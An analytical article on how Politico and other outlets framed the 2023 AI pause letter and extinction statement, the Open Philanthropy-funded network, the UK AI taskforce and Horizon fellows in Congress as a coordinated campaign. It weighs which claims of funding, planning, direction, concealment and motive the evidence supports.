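# How the press reported the 2023 AI extinction warnings as a coordinated campaign

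## The 2023 warnings, the groups behind them and what "coordinated" can mean

In 2023 AI researchers, executives and public figures signed two widely reported warnings about advanced AI, and the second named human extinction as a risk. From that September, Politico, Semafor and several commentators reported that a network of fellows, think tanks and advocacy groups with shared funders was bringing such warnings to government in London and Washington. Some commentators called all of this an influence campaign. Whether they were right depends partly on what they meant, because people use "coordinated" for anything from two charities with the same donor to a secret plan.

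### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also listed longer-term policies, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and legal liability for harm. It did not use the word "extinction", but it mentioned losing control of civilisation in the same paragraph as propaganda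 and the automation of jobs.

Anyone could sign the letter online. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the total later passed 31,000. The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk. Bengio signed on 29 March, a week after the letter's printed date, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The list of prominent names includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies that had most to lose from a pause.

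All three chief executives signed the extinction statement two months later. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the centre's *Statement on AI Risk* page, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, told the New York Times that the statement was short because a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message, a remark Columbia Journalism Review repeated in June 2023. The signatories did not all agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop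 it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic headed the corporate signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the academic ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and executives from Microsoft, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The centre said in the release that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact. Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben also signed.

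Several people, including Bengio and Russell, signed both texts, but the texts called for very different things. A six-month pause would have immediately disrupted work at the leading laboratories, whereas a laboratory could endorse the extinction statement without changing its work.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a report for Semafor, Matsakis (2023) placed its beginnings in Silicon Valley and at Oxford University in the 2010s. Its followers first concentrated on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Part of the movement later gave priority to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, and among these to AI. The movement's reputation was already damaged when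 reporters began to trace its reach in AI policy. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was one of its biggest backers and its most famous success, had been arrested on fraud charges in late 2022.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, dates its launch to 2011 and puts its total giving at $7 billion. Only part of that went to AI, as the organisation is also a large funder of global health and of work on farm animals. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it took up AI about ten years earlier because it reasoned that a very large outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Berger keeps some distance from the EA label, which he says carries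 "a lot of baggage", but he confirms that the organisation still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models, by Matsakis' count. The money went to several kinds of organisation:

- Research groups. Redwood Research, which studies the safety of AI systems, started with the grant-maker's help, and Berger said that it would not exist without philanthropy.
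- Think tanks. Examples are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security. The newer Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money through Rethink Priorities, another EA-linked think tank with an Open Philanthropy grant.
- Fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to begin with, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.
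- Advocacy groups. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy, and the Future of Life Institute had some Open Philanthropy money.

Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* adds forecasting centres, conferences and web forums that Moskovitz and other donors paid for. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, is among the network's most persistent critics, and her list of her own posts includes one on a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy funded the organisers of both 2023 warnings, but the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also had this donation. If that figure is right, the donation was twice as large as everything Open Philanthropy had by then spent on AI risk.

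US law treats research and lobbying differently. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do research and public education freely, but it may try to influence specific legislation only within limits. A full and fair analysis of a bill generally counts as research, even if it reaches a conclusion about the bill, as long as it does not urge readers to contact lawmakers. Organisations that want to lobby beyond these limits often set up a sister body under section 501(c)(4), which has no such limit but cannot offer donors a tax deduction for charitable gifts. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation must register if its lobbying costs exceed a set amount and it employs someone who makes repeated lobbying contacts and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A think-tank analyst can therefore lawfully brief a senator's staff on AI for years without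 appearing in any lobbying register.

### The reports

The main investigations appeared within about five months.

- 14 September 2023: Politico Europe, on the people and organisations behind Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI policy in Britain.
- 13 October 2023: Politico, on Open Philanthropy and the AI fellows working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.
- October 2023: Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, in two parts under the title "The AI Panic Campaign".
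- 20 October 2023: Semafor, on new AI think tanks in Washington.
- 3 December 2023: Politico, on congressional AI staff whose funding came from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft.
- 15 December 2023: Politico, on the part that the think tank RAND played in President Biden's executive order on AI.
- 26 December 2023: Politico, on a warning from members of Congress to a federal science agency about an AI grant to RAND.
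- 30 December 2023: Politico, on the clash of cultures between effective altruists and Washington's established technology policy world.
- 23 February 2024: Politico, on two nonprofits that had begun to lobby Congress directly about extinction risk.

Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying, wrote Politico's October and December reports. His 3 December report was about corporate money, so he was not looking only at effective altruists.

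### Five claims in one phrase

Writers have used various terms for this network. In *2023*, Techdirt's review of that year's "AI panic", Weiss-Blatt wrote of an "influence operation" and an influence campaign backed by billionaires. Readers can take such phrases to mean that the groups share a funder, plan together, take instructions from the funder, or hide all this. Readers often also conclude that nobody involved believes the warning. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

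In a hypothetical case, a wealthy donor supports three charities that work on floods. One employs hydrologists, one is a think tank on insurance law, and one sends staff to talk to lawmakers. All three call for a national levee fund in the same spring, and a newspaper reports a coordinated campaign.

Common funding means that several organisations receive money from the same source. The donor's grant list or the charities' accounts would quickly show whether this is so, and how much each charity depends on the donor. A charity that gets nine-tenths of its income from one person has reasons for caution that a charity getting a twentieth does not. But the accounts don't show whether the charities' directors have ever spoken to each other.

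To show joint planning, a reporter would have to find that the directors agreed on aims, messages or timing and divided the work. Meeting minutes, a draft passed between the offices or a participant's account of the arrangement would be enough. Similar wording in the same month is weak evidence, because all three charities may have read the same hydrology paper or prepared for the same committee hearing. Matsakis reported one claim of joint planning, from a person familiar with the matter who told her that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security. She did not name the person or describe what the two had coordinated, and neither organisation replied to her. The claim may well be true, but it could refer to a shared legislative strategy or to two researchers comparing publication dates.

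Message testing (surveys or experiments that compare wordings to find which persuades an audience best) is easily mistaken for joint planning. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter summary of Weiss-Blatt's two posts, describes her as accusing groups of testing narratives to manipulate public opinion. If the levee lobbyists run such a survey on their own, they have planned their own campaign. The survey is evidence of joint planning with the other two charities only if those charities helped to design it or agreed to use the results. Somebody has to draft an open letter, choose a date and collect the names, so both of the 2023 warnings were openly coordinated, in the sense that every petition is.

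Funder direction is a stronger charge and harder to prove. It means that the funder decides what the grantees say or do. A contract that made the money conditional on support for the levee fund would show this, as would written instructions or a grant that ended because the hydrologists had published an unwelcome result. But a donor who believes in levees will look for charities that already favour them, and will end up with three grantees in full agreement without instructing any of them. From the outside, this looks the same as direction. The best test is whether the hydrologists keep their grant after publishing a paper against levees. If they do, direction is much less likely.

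Selection can still do harm. It affects whose opinions have enough funding behind them for an office in Washington, and a lawmaker who hears from all three charities may mistake one donor's taste for three independent judgments. Matsakis made a similar criticism when she argued that the new AI groups, despite differing on details, belonged to one broad ideological tradition, and that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside it. That criticism can be correct even if no funder ever directed anyone.

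Concealment means that someone hid the funding tie or the joint effort from the people they hoped to influence. Good evidence would include a false answer to a lawmaker's question, a donor's name missing from a form that required it, or a payment routed through an intermediary to disguise its origin. The extreme case is astroturfing, in which organisers present a funded effort as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Many cases are less clear. If the donor lists all three grants on a public website and the lobbyist never mentions them in meetings, nobody has hidden the grants, but the lawmaker's aide may not know they exist. Calling this concealment goes too far, though the aide could reasonably have wanted to be told.

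A single adverb can add a claim of concealment to a story. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Politico had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington" by funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. The salaries are evidence of funding, but to justify "covertly" one would need to know what the offices that took the fellows knew about who was paying.

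Insincere motive is independent of the other four. The flood charities could share a donor, a plan and a secret and still believe everything they say about the levees. A cement manufacturer with no allies might call for levees only to sell cement. Even then, sales figures showing that it stood to gain would not prove it was lying, because people often believe what it is in their interest to believe. Better evidence of insincerity would be private messages that contradict the public position, or conduct that makes no sense for someone who holds it.

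Doubts about motive were also the earliest. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times raised the question of a marketing ploy in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), months before any of the reports on fellows and think tanks. A week later Columbia Journalism Review described a common complaint that industry leaders exaggerated the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, whose work the pause letter cites in its first footnote. She accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract from data theft, energy use and bias. These critics were aiming at people who sold AI, and their charge does not automatically apply to a professor or a charity. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made this distinction in an October 2023 essay, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*. They thought the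 "doomsayers" badly mistaken and were scathing about the influence of effective altruism, but they accepted that these people "mean the words they use". They saw a simpler motive, money, in some of those who argued from national security and competition with China. By March 2024 the suspicion had reached the nonprofits. Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, summarised Politico's February report on the two lobbying groups and remarked that many critics saw their effort as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition.

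## Politico Europe on the advisers behind Rishi Sunak's AI policy

Laurie Clarke's article for Politico Europe, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, appeared on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Clarke claimed that British AI policy had changed direction within six months and that people tied to effective altruism had helped to change it. She had several kinds of evidence:

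- Funding. Three of the four organisations that had just become partners of the government's new AI taskforce had money from effective altruist sources.
- Appointments. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, was preparing the summit on the prime minister's behalf.
- Secondments. People from outside groups were working in government on temporary loan.
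- A memo. It came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, and concerned the presentation of a paper on licensing at No. 10 Downing Street.
- Testimony. One researcher spoke anonymously, and some critics spoke under their own names.

### What had changed in six months

In March 2023 the government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and no new regulator. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on an effective altruist forum, reproduces the official note of the meeting, which lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In June Sunak announced the summit. In October, a month after Clarke's article, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan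 and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak wanted other nations to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

Clarke was therefore right that the government's priorities had changed, though what it said about AI changed much more than the law did. Officials still defended the white paper's light approach in their note of the May meeting, and Sunak left office in July 2024 without introducing licensing.

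That meeting took place six days before the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement. All three executives spoke to the prime minister in person, so they did not need a think tank or a seconded researcher to tell him that AI might be dangerous.

### The partners and their funders

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its partners in its first progress report, a week before Clarke's article. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Collective Intelligence Project, another non-profit, worked on new ways of governing technology, and the Center for AI Safety was to help the taskforce deal with the wider scientific community. Trail of Bits was a commercial cybersecurity firm, so Clarke's three were presumably the non-profits.

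She could have counted more groups with Open Philanthropy funding. Under the entry for ARC Evals, the taskforce added that it would also work with Redwood Research and a team at RAND. Redwood had started with Open Philanthropy's help, so at least four of the six outside groups had such funding. The proportion soon changed because the list grew. Hogarth counted 11 partners in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the companies Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific among them.

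This is good evidence of common funding. There was also joint planning, but by the government, whose taskforce gave each partner its own job, such as cybersecurity for Trail of Bits and the social effects of AI for the Collective Intelligence Project. Nothing in the partner list suggests that a funder chose those jobs.

The taskforce named its partners in its report but not their donors. It described the Center for AI Safety as a non-profit without mentioning that Open Philanthropy had paid for much of its work. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so this was not concealment, but a sentence on funding would have been useful, especially because the taskforce said in the same report that a "neutral third party" should test AI models. It meant neutral towards AI companies, and did not discuss neutrality towards a large donor.

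The government also had few sources of expertise. When Hogarth arrived in June, his department employed one researcher on the most advanced AI, who had three years' experience and had interrupted his doctorate to take the job. Very few organisations had tested models for catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy had funded several of them. Any government that wanted this expertise in the summer of 2023 would probably have chosen the same advisers. That makes a secret plan less likely, but it also shows how much influence a donor can gain by funding a speciality before anyone else wants it.

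Paul Christiano's ties to both the taskforce and one of its partners deserved more attention than the number of partners. He sat on the taskforce's advisory board and had co-founded ARC, the research centre that ARC Evals belonged to. The taskforce disclosed his role at ARC and its own partnership with ARC Evals in the same report, but did not connect them. The rest of the board looks much less like an effective altruist network. The board's seven initial members included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

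### Hogarth's investments and Clifford's appeal

In April 2023, before he became chair of the taskforce, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that called for a slower race towards superhuman AI. But when he took the job, he held shares in four companies whose business fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described how it dealt with Hogarth's financial interests in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so that he would gain nothing from any later rise, and arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share inside information with his other businesses. He also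 sold his stake in Faculty, which the department did not consider within the taskforce's scope but which later became a partner. The account, last updated in February 2025, gives no dates for the sales, so it does not show what Hogarth still owned on the day Clarke's article appeared.

These are serious interests, but they have little to do with effective altruism. An investor in Anthropic may favour rules that suit Anthropic whatever he thinks about the far future. Other British journalists combined the two concerns. The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" in its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) and counted several adherents of effective altruism among its members. Byline Times warned of undue influence by private interests in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). But someone who believes AI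 could kill everyone might want an AI company closed down despite having a financial interest in its success. Reporters need different evidence for financial interests and beliefs, and the official remedies also differ, since a department can order an adviser to sell shares but can hardly order him to change his beliefs.

Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after he left office, which has kept open the question of company influence, though the job is not evidence of his motives in 2023. In the UK Government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviews such jobs warned him of a "reasonable concern" that the appointment could seem to offer unfair access to government. He had told the committee that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters.

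Clifford had more roles than Hogarth. He told TIME that until 2023 governments had no established way to communicate with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was on first-name terms with the people who ran them. Clifford writes on his website that he led the design work for the taskforce. He then became vice-chair of its advisory board and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, while also chairing a government research agency. The taskforce was proud of these overlapping roles and cited his appointment as proof of "the level of coordination across UK initiatives".

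Clarke reported that Clifford had given a speech urging effective altruists to join the government. The speech is some of her best evidence that the movement's members were welcome there, but it is poor evidence of hidden influence because Clifford made the appeal openly. It also suggests that some of the initiative came from the government, which was short of technical staff and also asked for applications in the taskforce's progress report.

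That does not make the appeal harmless. Most voters and MPs would not have heard it, and a request addressed to one movement will bring in more of its members than a general advertisement would. Clarke's readers had good reason to ask whether Clifford had made similar speeches to people who study discrimination or labour law. But this is a question about balance, which Parliament could put to him. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of a public session on 8 November, six days after the summit, in which MPs asked Clifford and a senior official more than a hundred questions.

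### Secondments, the memo and the unnamed researcher

The taskforce announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, would join it on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. It did not say who would pay them. Home organisations often keep paying seconded staff, and if that happened here, private donors were subsidising government work. The public ought to know about such an arrangement, even though it would show only common funding.

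The memo from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is stronger evidence than the funding figures because it linked a particular organisation to a particular policy and to the prime minister's office. It is evidence of access and of an attempt to persuade, but not of joint planning. Jess Whittlestone, the centre's head of AI policy, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that discussed licences for the most capable models and is listed on GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* page. If that was the paper in question, it was certainly a joint effort that included people from AI companies, but everyone involved had put their name to it. Who would gain from licensing became a bigger dispute in Washington a month later.

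A visit to No. 10 can remain private without anyone breaking a rule. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients, so a think tank that argues its own case does not have to register. Clarke therefore told the public about a visit that official records might never have shown. But the think tank did publish its general advice. In August 2023 it released *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a long guide for policymakers, with CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The institute's defence and security programme supported that research, so the think tank's policy work did not depend only on effective altruist donors.

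Readers cannot check the anonymous researcher's testimony. People who depend on a small field for jobs and grants may have good reasons to withhold their names, and Clarke presumably knew who the researcher was. But one unnamed person's impression is not enough to establish joint planning or direction by funders.

Andrea Miotti was among the critics who alleged capture by name. He worked on policy at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and campaigned for tight limits on advanced AI, so the article's critics of influence included someone who clearly took the danger seriously. Miotti also had a tie to the taskforce's chair, Hogarth, who had held shares in Conjecture. By December the charge had become much cruder. In spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a columnist wrote, "The weirdos have captured Westminster", and attributed their respectability to billionaires'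 money.

### The replies

Clarke let the people she wrote about respond, and Politico printed their replies. The government denied the charge. Michael Levine replied for Open Philanthropy and Whittlestone for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, offered a different explanation. He argued that people like him had been petitioning the government for years, and that the world had changed, not the lobbying. The parliamentary record supports this. In 2021 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, submitted *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to a House of Lords inquiry. In it he proposed a set of government units to deal with extreme risks, including climate change, failures of the electrical grid and the use of AI in nuclear command. Two years later ChatGPT was in daily use and hundreds of scientists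 had signed the extinction statement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit.

Belfield's argument explains the timing well, but it explains less well why the government turned to these particular advisers. Years of lobbying can have little effect until ministers suddenly need a policy, and then people who have one ready have a great advantage. Their influence would be real even if they had not changed their methods.

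Clifford noticed something similar on a larger scale in China. In the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that the risks people there wanted to discuss closely resembled those in posts on effective altruist forums. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI talked about autonomous replication, which ARC Evals tested for. He said he did not know how much of this the movement had caused. Chinese researchers may have read the same forums, or they may have developed the same worries by looking at the same technology. If they developed those worries independently, British officials could also have reached their new position without much help from effective altruists.

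### Two errors

Clarke wrote that effective altruists broadly believe super-intelligent AI should be pursued "at all costs". Effective altruists who discussed the article online rightly objected. The movement's largest funder had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on preventing harm from AI, and the memo in Clarke's article was about a plan to make companies ask permission before building the most advanced models. People who wanted superintelligence regardless of the danger would not want such a plan. It would have been fair to say that many effective altruists expect enormous benefits from safe superintelligence, and that some have worked at the companies trying to build it, as Christiano did at OpenAI.

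A reposted copy of the article also gets the name of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrong. Whoever copied it may have introduced the error, which doesn't affect the argument. The sentence about superintelligence does more harm, because readers who believe it will think the campaign for safety rules is a cover for something else. It is unclear whether Politico corrected either error.

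## Politico on the fellows placed in Congress

A month after Clarke's article, Brendan Bordelon made a similar case about the United States in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. Several senators were working on AI bills at the time, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was bringing executives and researchers together in closed forums. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics he quoted feared that these fellows would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation, and that the rules the network favoured would protect the leading AI companies.

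### How a fellowship works

Groups outside government often pay for specialists to work in Congress. The U.S. Senate employment office's list, *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), includes Horizon a few lines below the Geological Society of America. Politico named the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit like Horizon cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in a federal agency. Congress also has its own ethics rules. According to *How to host a fellow*, a guide from TechCongress, another nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, a fellow should not replace a regular employee, and the host office may not contribute to the fellow's costs, so someone outside Congress has to pay them.

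Horizon took over a programme that Open Philanthropy had started under its own name in 2021. The first 15 fellows began work in the summer of 2022. On the page Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the grant-maker set out the steps for the next group, due to start in 2023:

1. Recruitment. Candidates for Congress needed several years' professional experience and expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology, but no background in policy. They sent in a CV, short answers and an essay, and outside advisers helped to assess them.
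2. Training. Those bound for Congress had three weeks of full-time training in Washington. Those bound for agencies and think tanks had ten weeks part-time.
3. Matching. Congressional finalists then had three weeks to find an office. The organisers suggested hosts, made introductions and coached people for interviews, but the finalist had to win the place, and anyone who failed left the programme.
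4. Placement. A congressional fellow worked full-time for 12 months on a stipend of $105,000, plus $15,000 for health care, and could renew for a second year.

The host still directs all of a Horizon fellow's work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026), a notice for people who want to start in 2027. Horizon pays the fellows, who decide which hosts to pursue.

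Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and these rules support his claim. The organisers still had influence, because they chose whom to train and advised finalists on where to apply. After the first year, renewing a fellowship required the agreement of Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host. In principle, a funder could refuse to renew a fellow who had helped with a bill it opposed, but Bordelon reported no case of this.

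### Six posts in Congress

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, recorded $2,869,940 in funding for the first cohort in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, dated January 2022. Politico rounded this to nearly $3 million. The total is about $190,000 for each of the 15 fellows, though some of it went to host organisations and running costs. The Washington Examiner later called this sum seed funding for Horizon, which is not quite right, because Horizon's founders were then consultants to Open Philanthropy and did not yet have a legal entity that could pay salaries.

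The figure of "more than a dozen" fellows also included those in think tanks and federal agencies. In Congress, Bordelon named four Senate offices and two committees where Horizon fellows worked or had worked. Six posts are very few in an institution with 535 voting members and thousands of staff, and they do not justify a headline about a takeover of Washington. But they were good posts, because Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs taken inside September's forum, which was closed to the press, show at least two of the fellows.

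Were they writing the laws? Bordelon thought they appeared to be taking direct roles, and cited an Open Philanthropy page that gave "drafting legislation" as one of a congressional fellow's activities. That page was a job description from before the fellows started, and the same list includes preparing for hearings and building coalitions, which are ordinary work for a legislative aide. The offices' own answers are better evidence:

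- Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, had an AI fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the senator's licensing plan, and said that Blumenthal made his own decisions.
- Martin Heinrich, Democrat of New Mexico, decided his own policy, according to his spokesperson, and senior staff always supervised his AI fellow.
- Todd Young, Republican of Indiana, had a biosecurity fellow with "limited involvement in AI policymaking", who was mainly helping with his work on a biotechnology commission.
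- Mike Rounds, Republican of South Dakota, did not respond to several requests.
- The House Science Committee had a fellow who worked under its policy staff on the committee's own AI priorities, among them innovation and American competitiveness.
- The Senate Commerce Committee had since hired its fellow, who had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

None of them confirmed that a fellow had drafted an AI bill. Blumenthal's refusal matters most, because he co-wrote the licensing proposal and his fellow's previous employer would probably have needed a licence. But that problem came from the fellow's last job and would have been just as serious if a university had paid the salary.

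### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on topics where their funders might gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

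The first rule would end most specialist fellowships, since their sponsors presumably have views on policy in their field, as a geological society would on mining law. The rule about gain is more useful, but applying it requires knowing whether Open Philanthropy stood to gain from AI legislation. Bordelon had collected a good deal of evidence on this.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy,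 was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once lived with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

Michael Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that the OpenAI money had been a grant for safety work, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think anyone involved was after money. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. These are good answers to a charge of personal greed, but they address loyalty less well. People can want a company to do well because they sit on its board or are married to its president, even if they never earn anything from it. A federal official married to a company's president would normally have to stay out of decisions about that company.

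Karnofsky and Muehlhauser did not make decisions in Congress, however. To affect a bill, their loyalties would have had to influence Horizon, then the fellow, then the fellow's supervisor and finally the senator. Bordelon documented the funding at the start of this chain but none of the later steps.

He did not report one detail that makes the connection slightly more direct. *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a question-and-answer session on an effective altruist forum in August 2021, named Muehlhauser as the fellowship's programme officer. By the time of Politico's article, Muehlhauser, who had been responsible for the programme at Open Philanthropy, was on the board of an AI company. Levine said that the grant-maker "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" even in the early period. That may be true, but Muehlhauser's two roles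 were still worth asking about.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for many years, made a more serious charge. He said the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly separate foundation.

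The public record does not show a deliberate attempt to hide the funding. Open Philanthropy published the grant and listed the first fellows by name beside their host organisations, and Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. But the fellowship no longer carried its funder's name after it moved to Horizon, so an aide who met a "Horizon fellow" would have had to look up who was paying. Skaggs's proposed remedy of full disclosure was reasonable whatever the motive.

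Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant. He said the number was "in flux" and depended on how many placements were extended. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico's readers therefore could not tell how much Horizon still depended on its first donor.

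### Whether the programme selected for belief

Spokespeople for both organisations said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Bordelon contrasted this with a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it was willing to consider applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer had that wording.

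In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". Bordelon, to his credit, quoted both passages. In them, Open Philanthropy asked for an interest in a subject. Someone can be very interested in catastrophic risk and still think that others exaggerate it, so the denial is believable on the evidence of this document alone.

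An earlier text is much harder to reconcile with it. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the 2021 announcement, listed three things the organisers would mostly look for besides suitable seniority. The first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.) The application form asked how the candidate's interests and plans fitted with Open Philanthropy's goals. When a forum user asked how the programme differed from similar ones, the organisers replied that they were "particularly excited" about fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

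A candidate who was interested in AI but thought Congress should deal with biased hiring software first could hardly have claimed to be aligned with longtermist priorities. These posts were public, and they would have supported Bordelon's case better than the document he used.

The criteria may have changed afterwards. For the 2023 group, Open Philanthropy asked for an interest in the long-term impacts of AI and biotechnology, or relevant experience or expertise, which a sceptic could have. Zwetsloot may therefore have correctly described Horizon's practice as of October 2023. But the fellows Politico counted would have applied in 2021 or 2022, and in 2021 the organisers openly preferred people who shared the funder's priorities.

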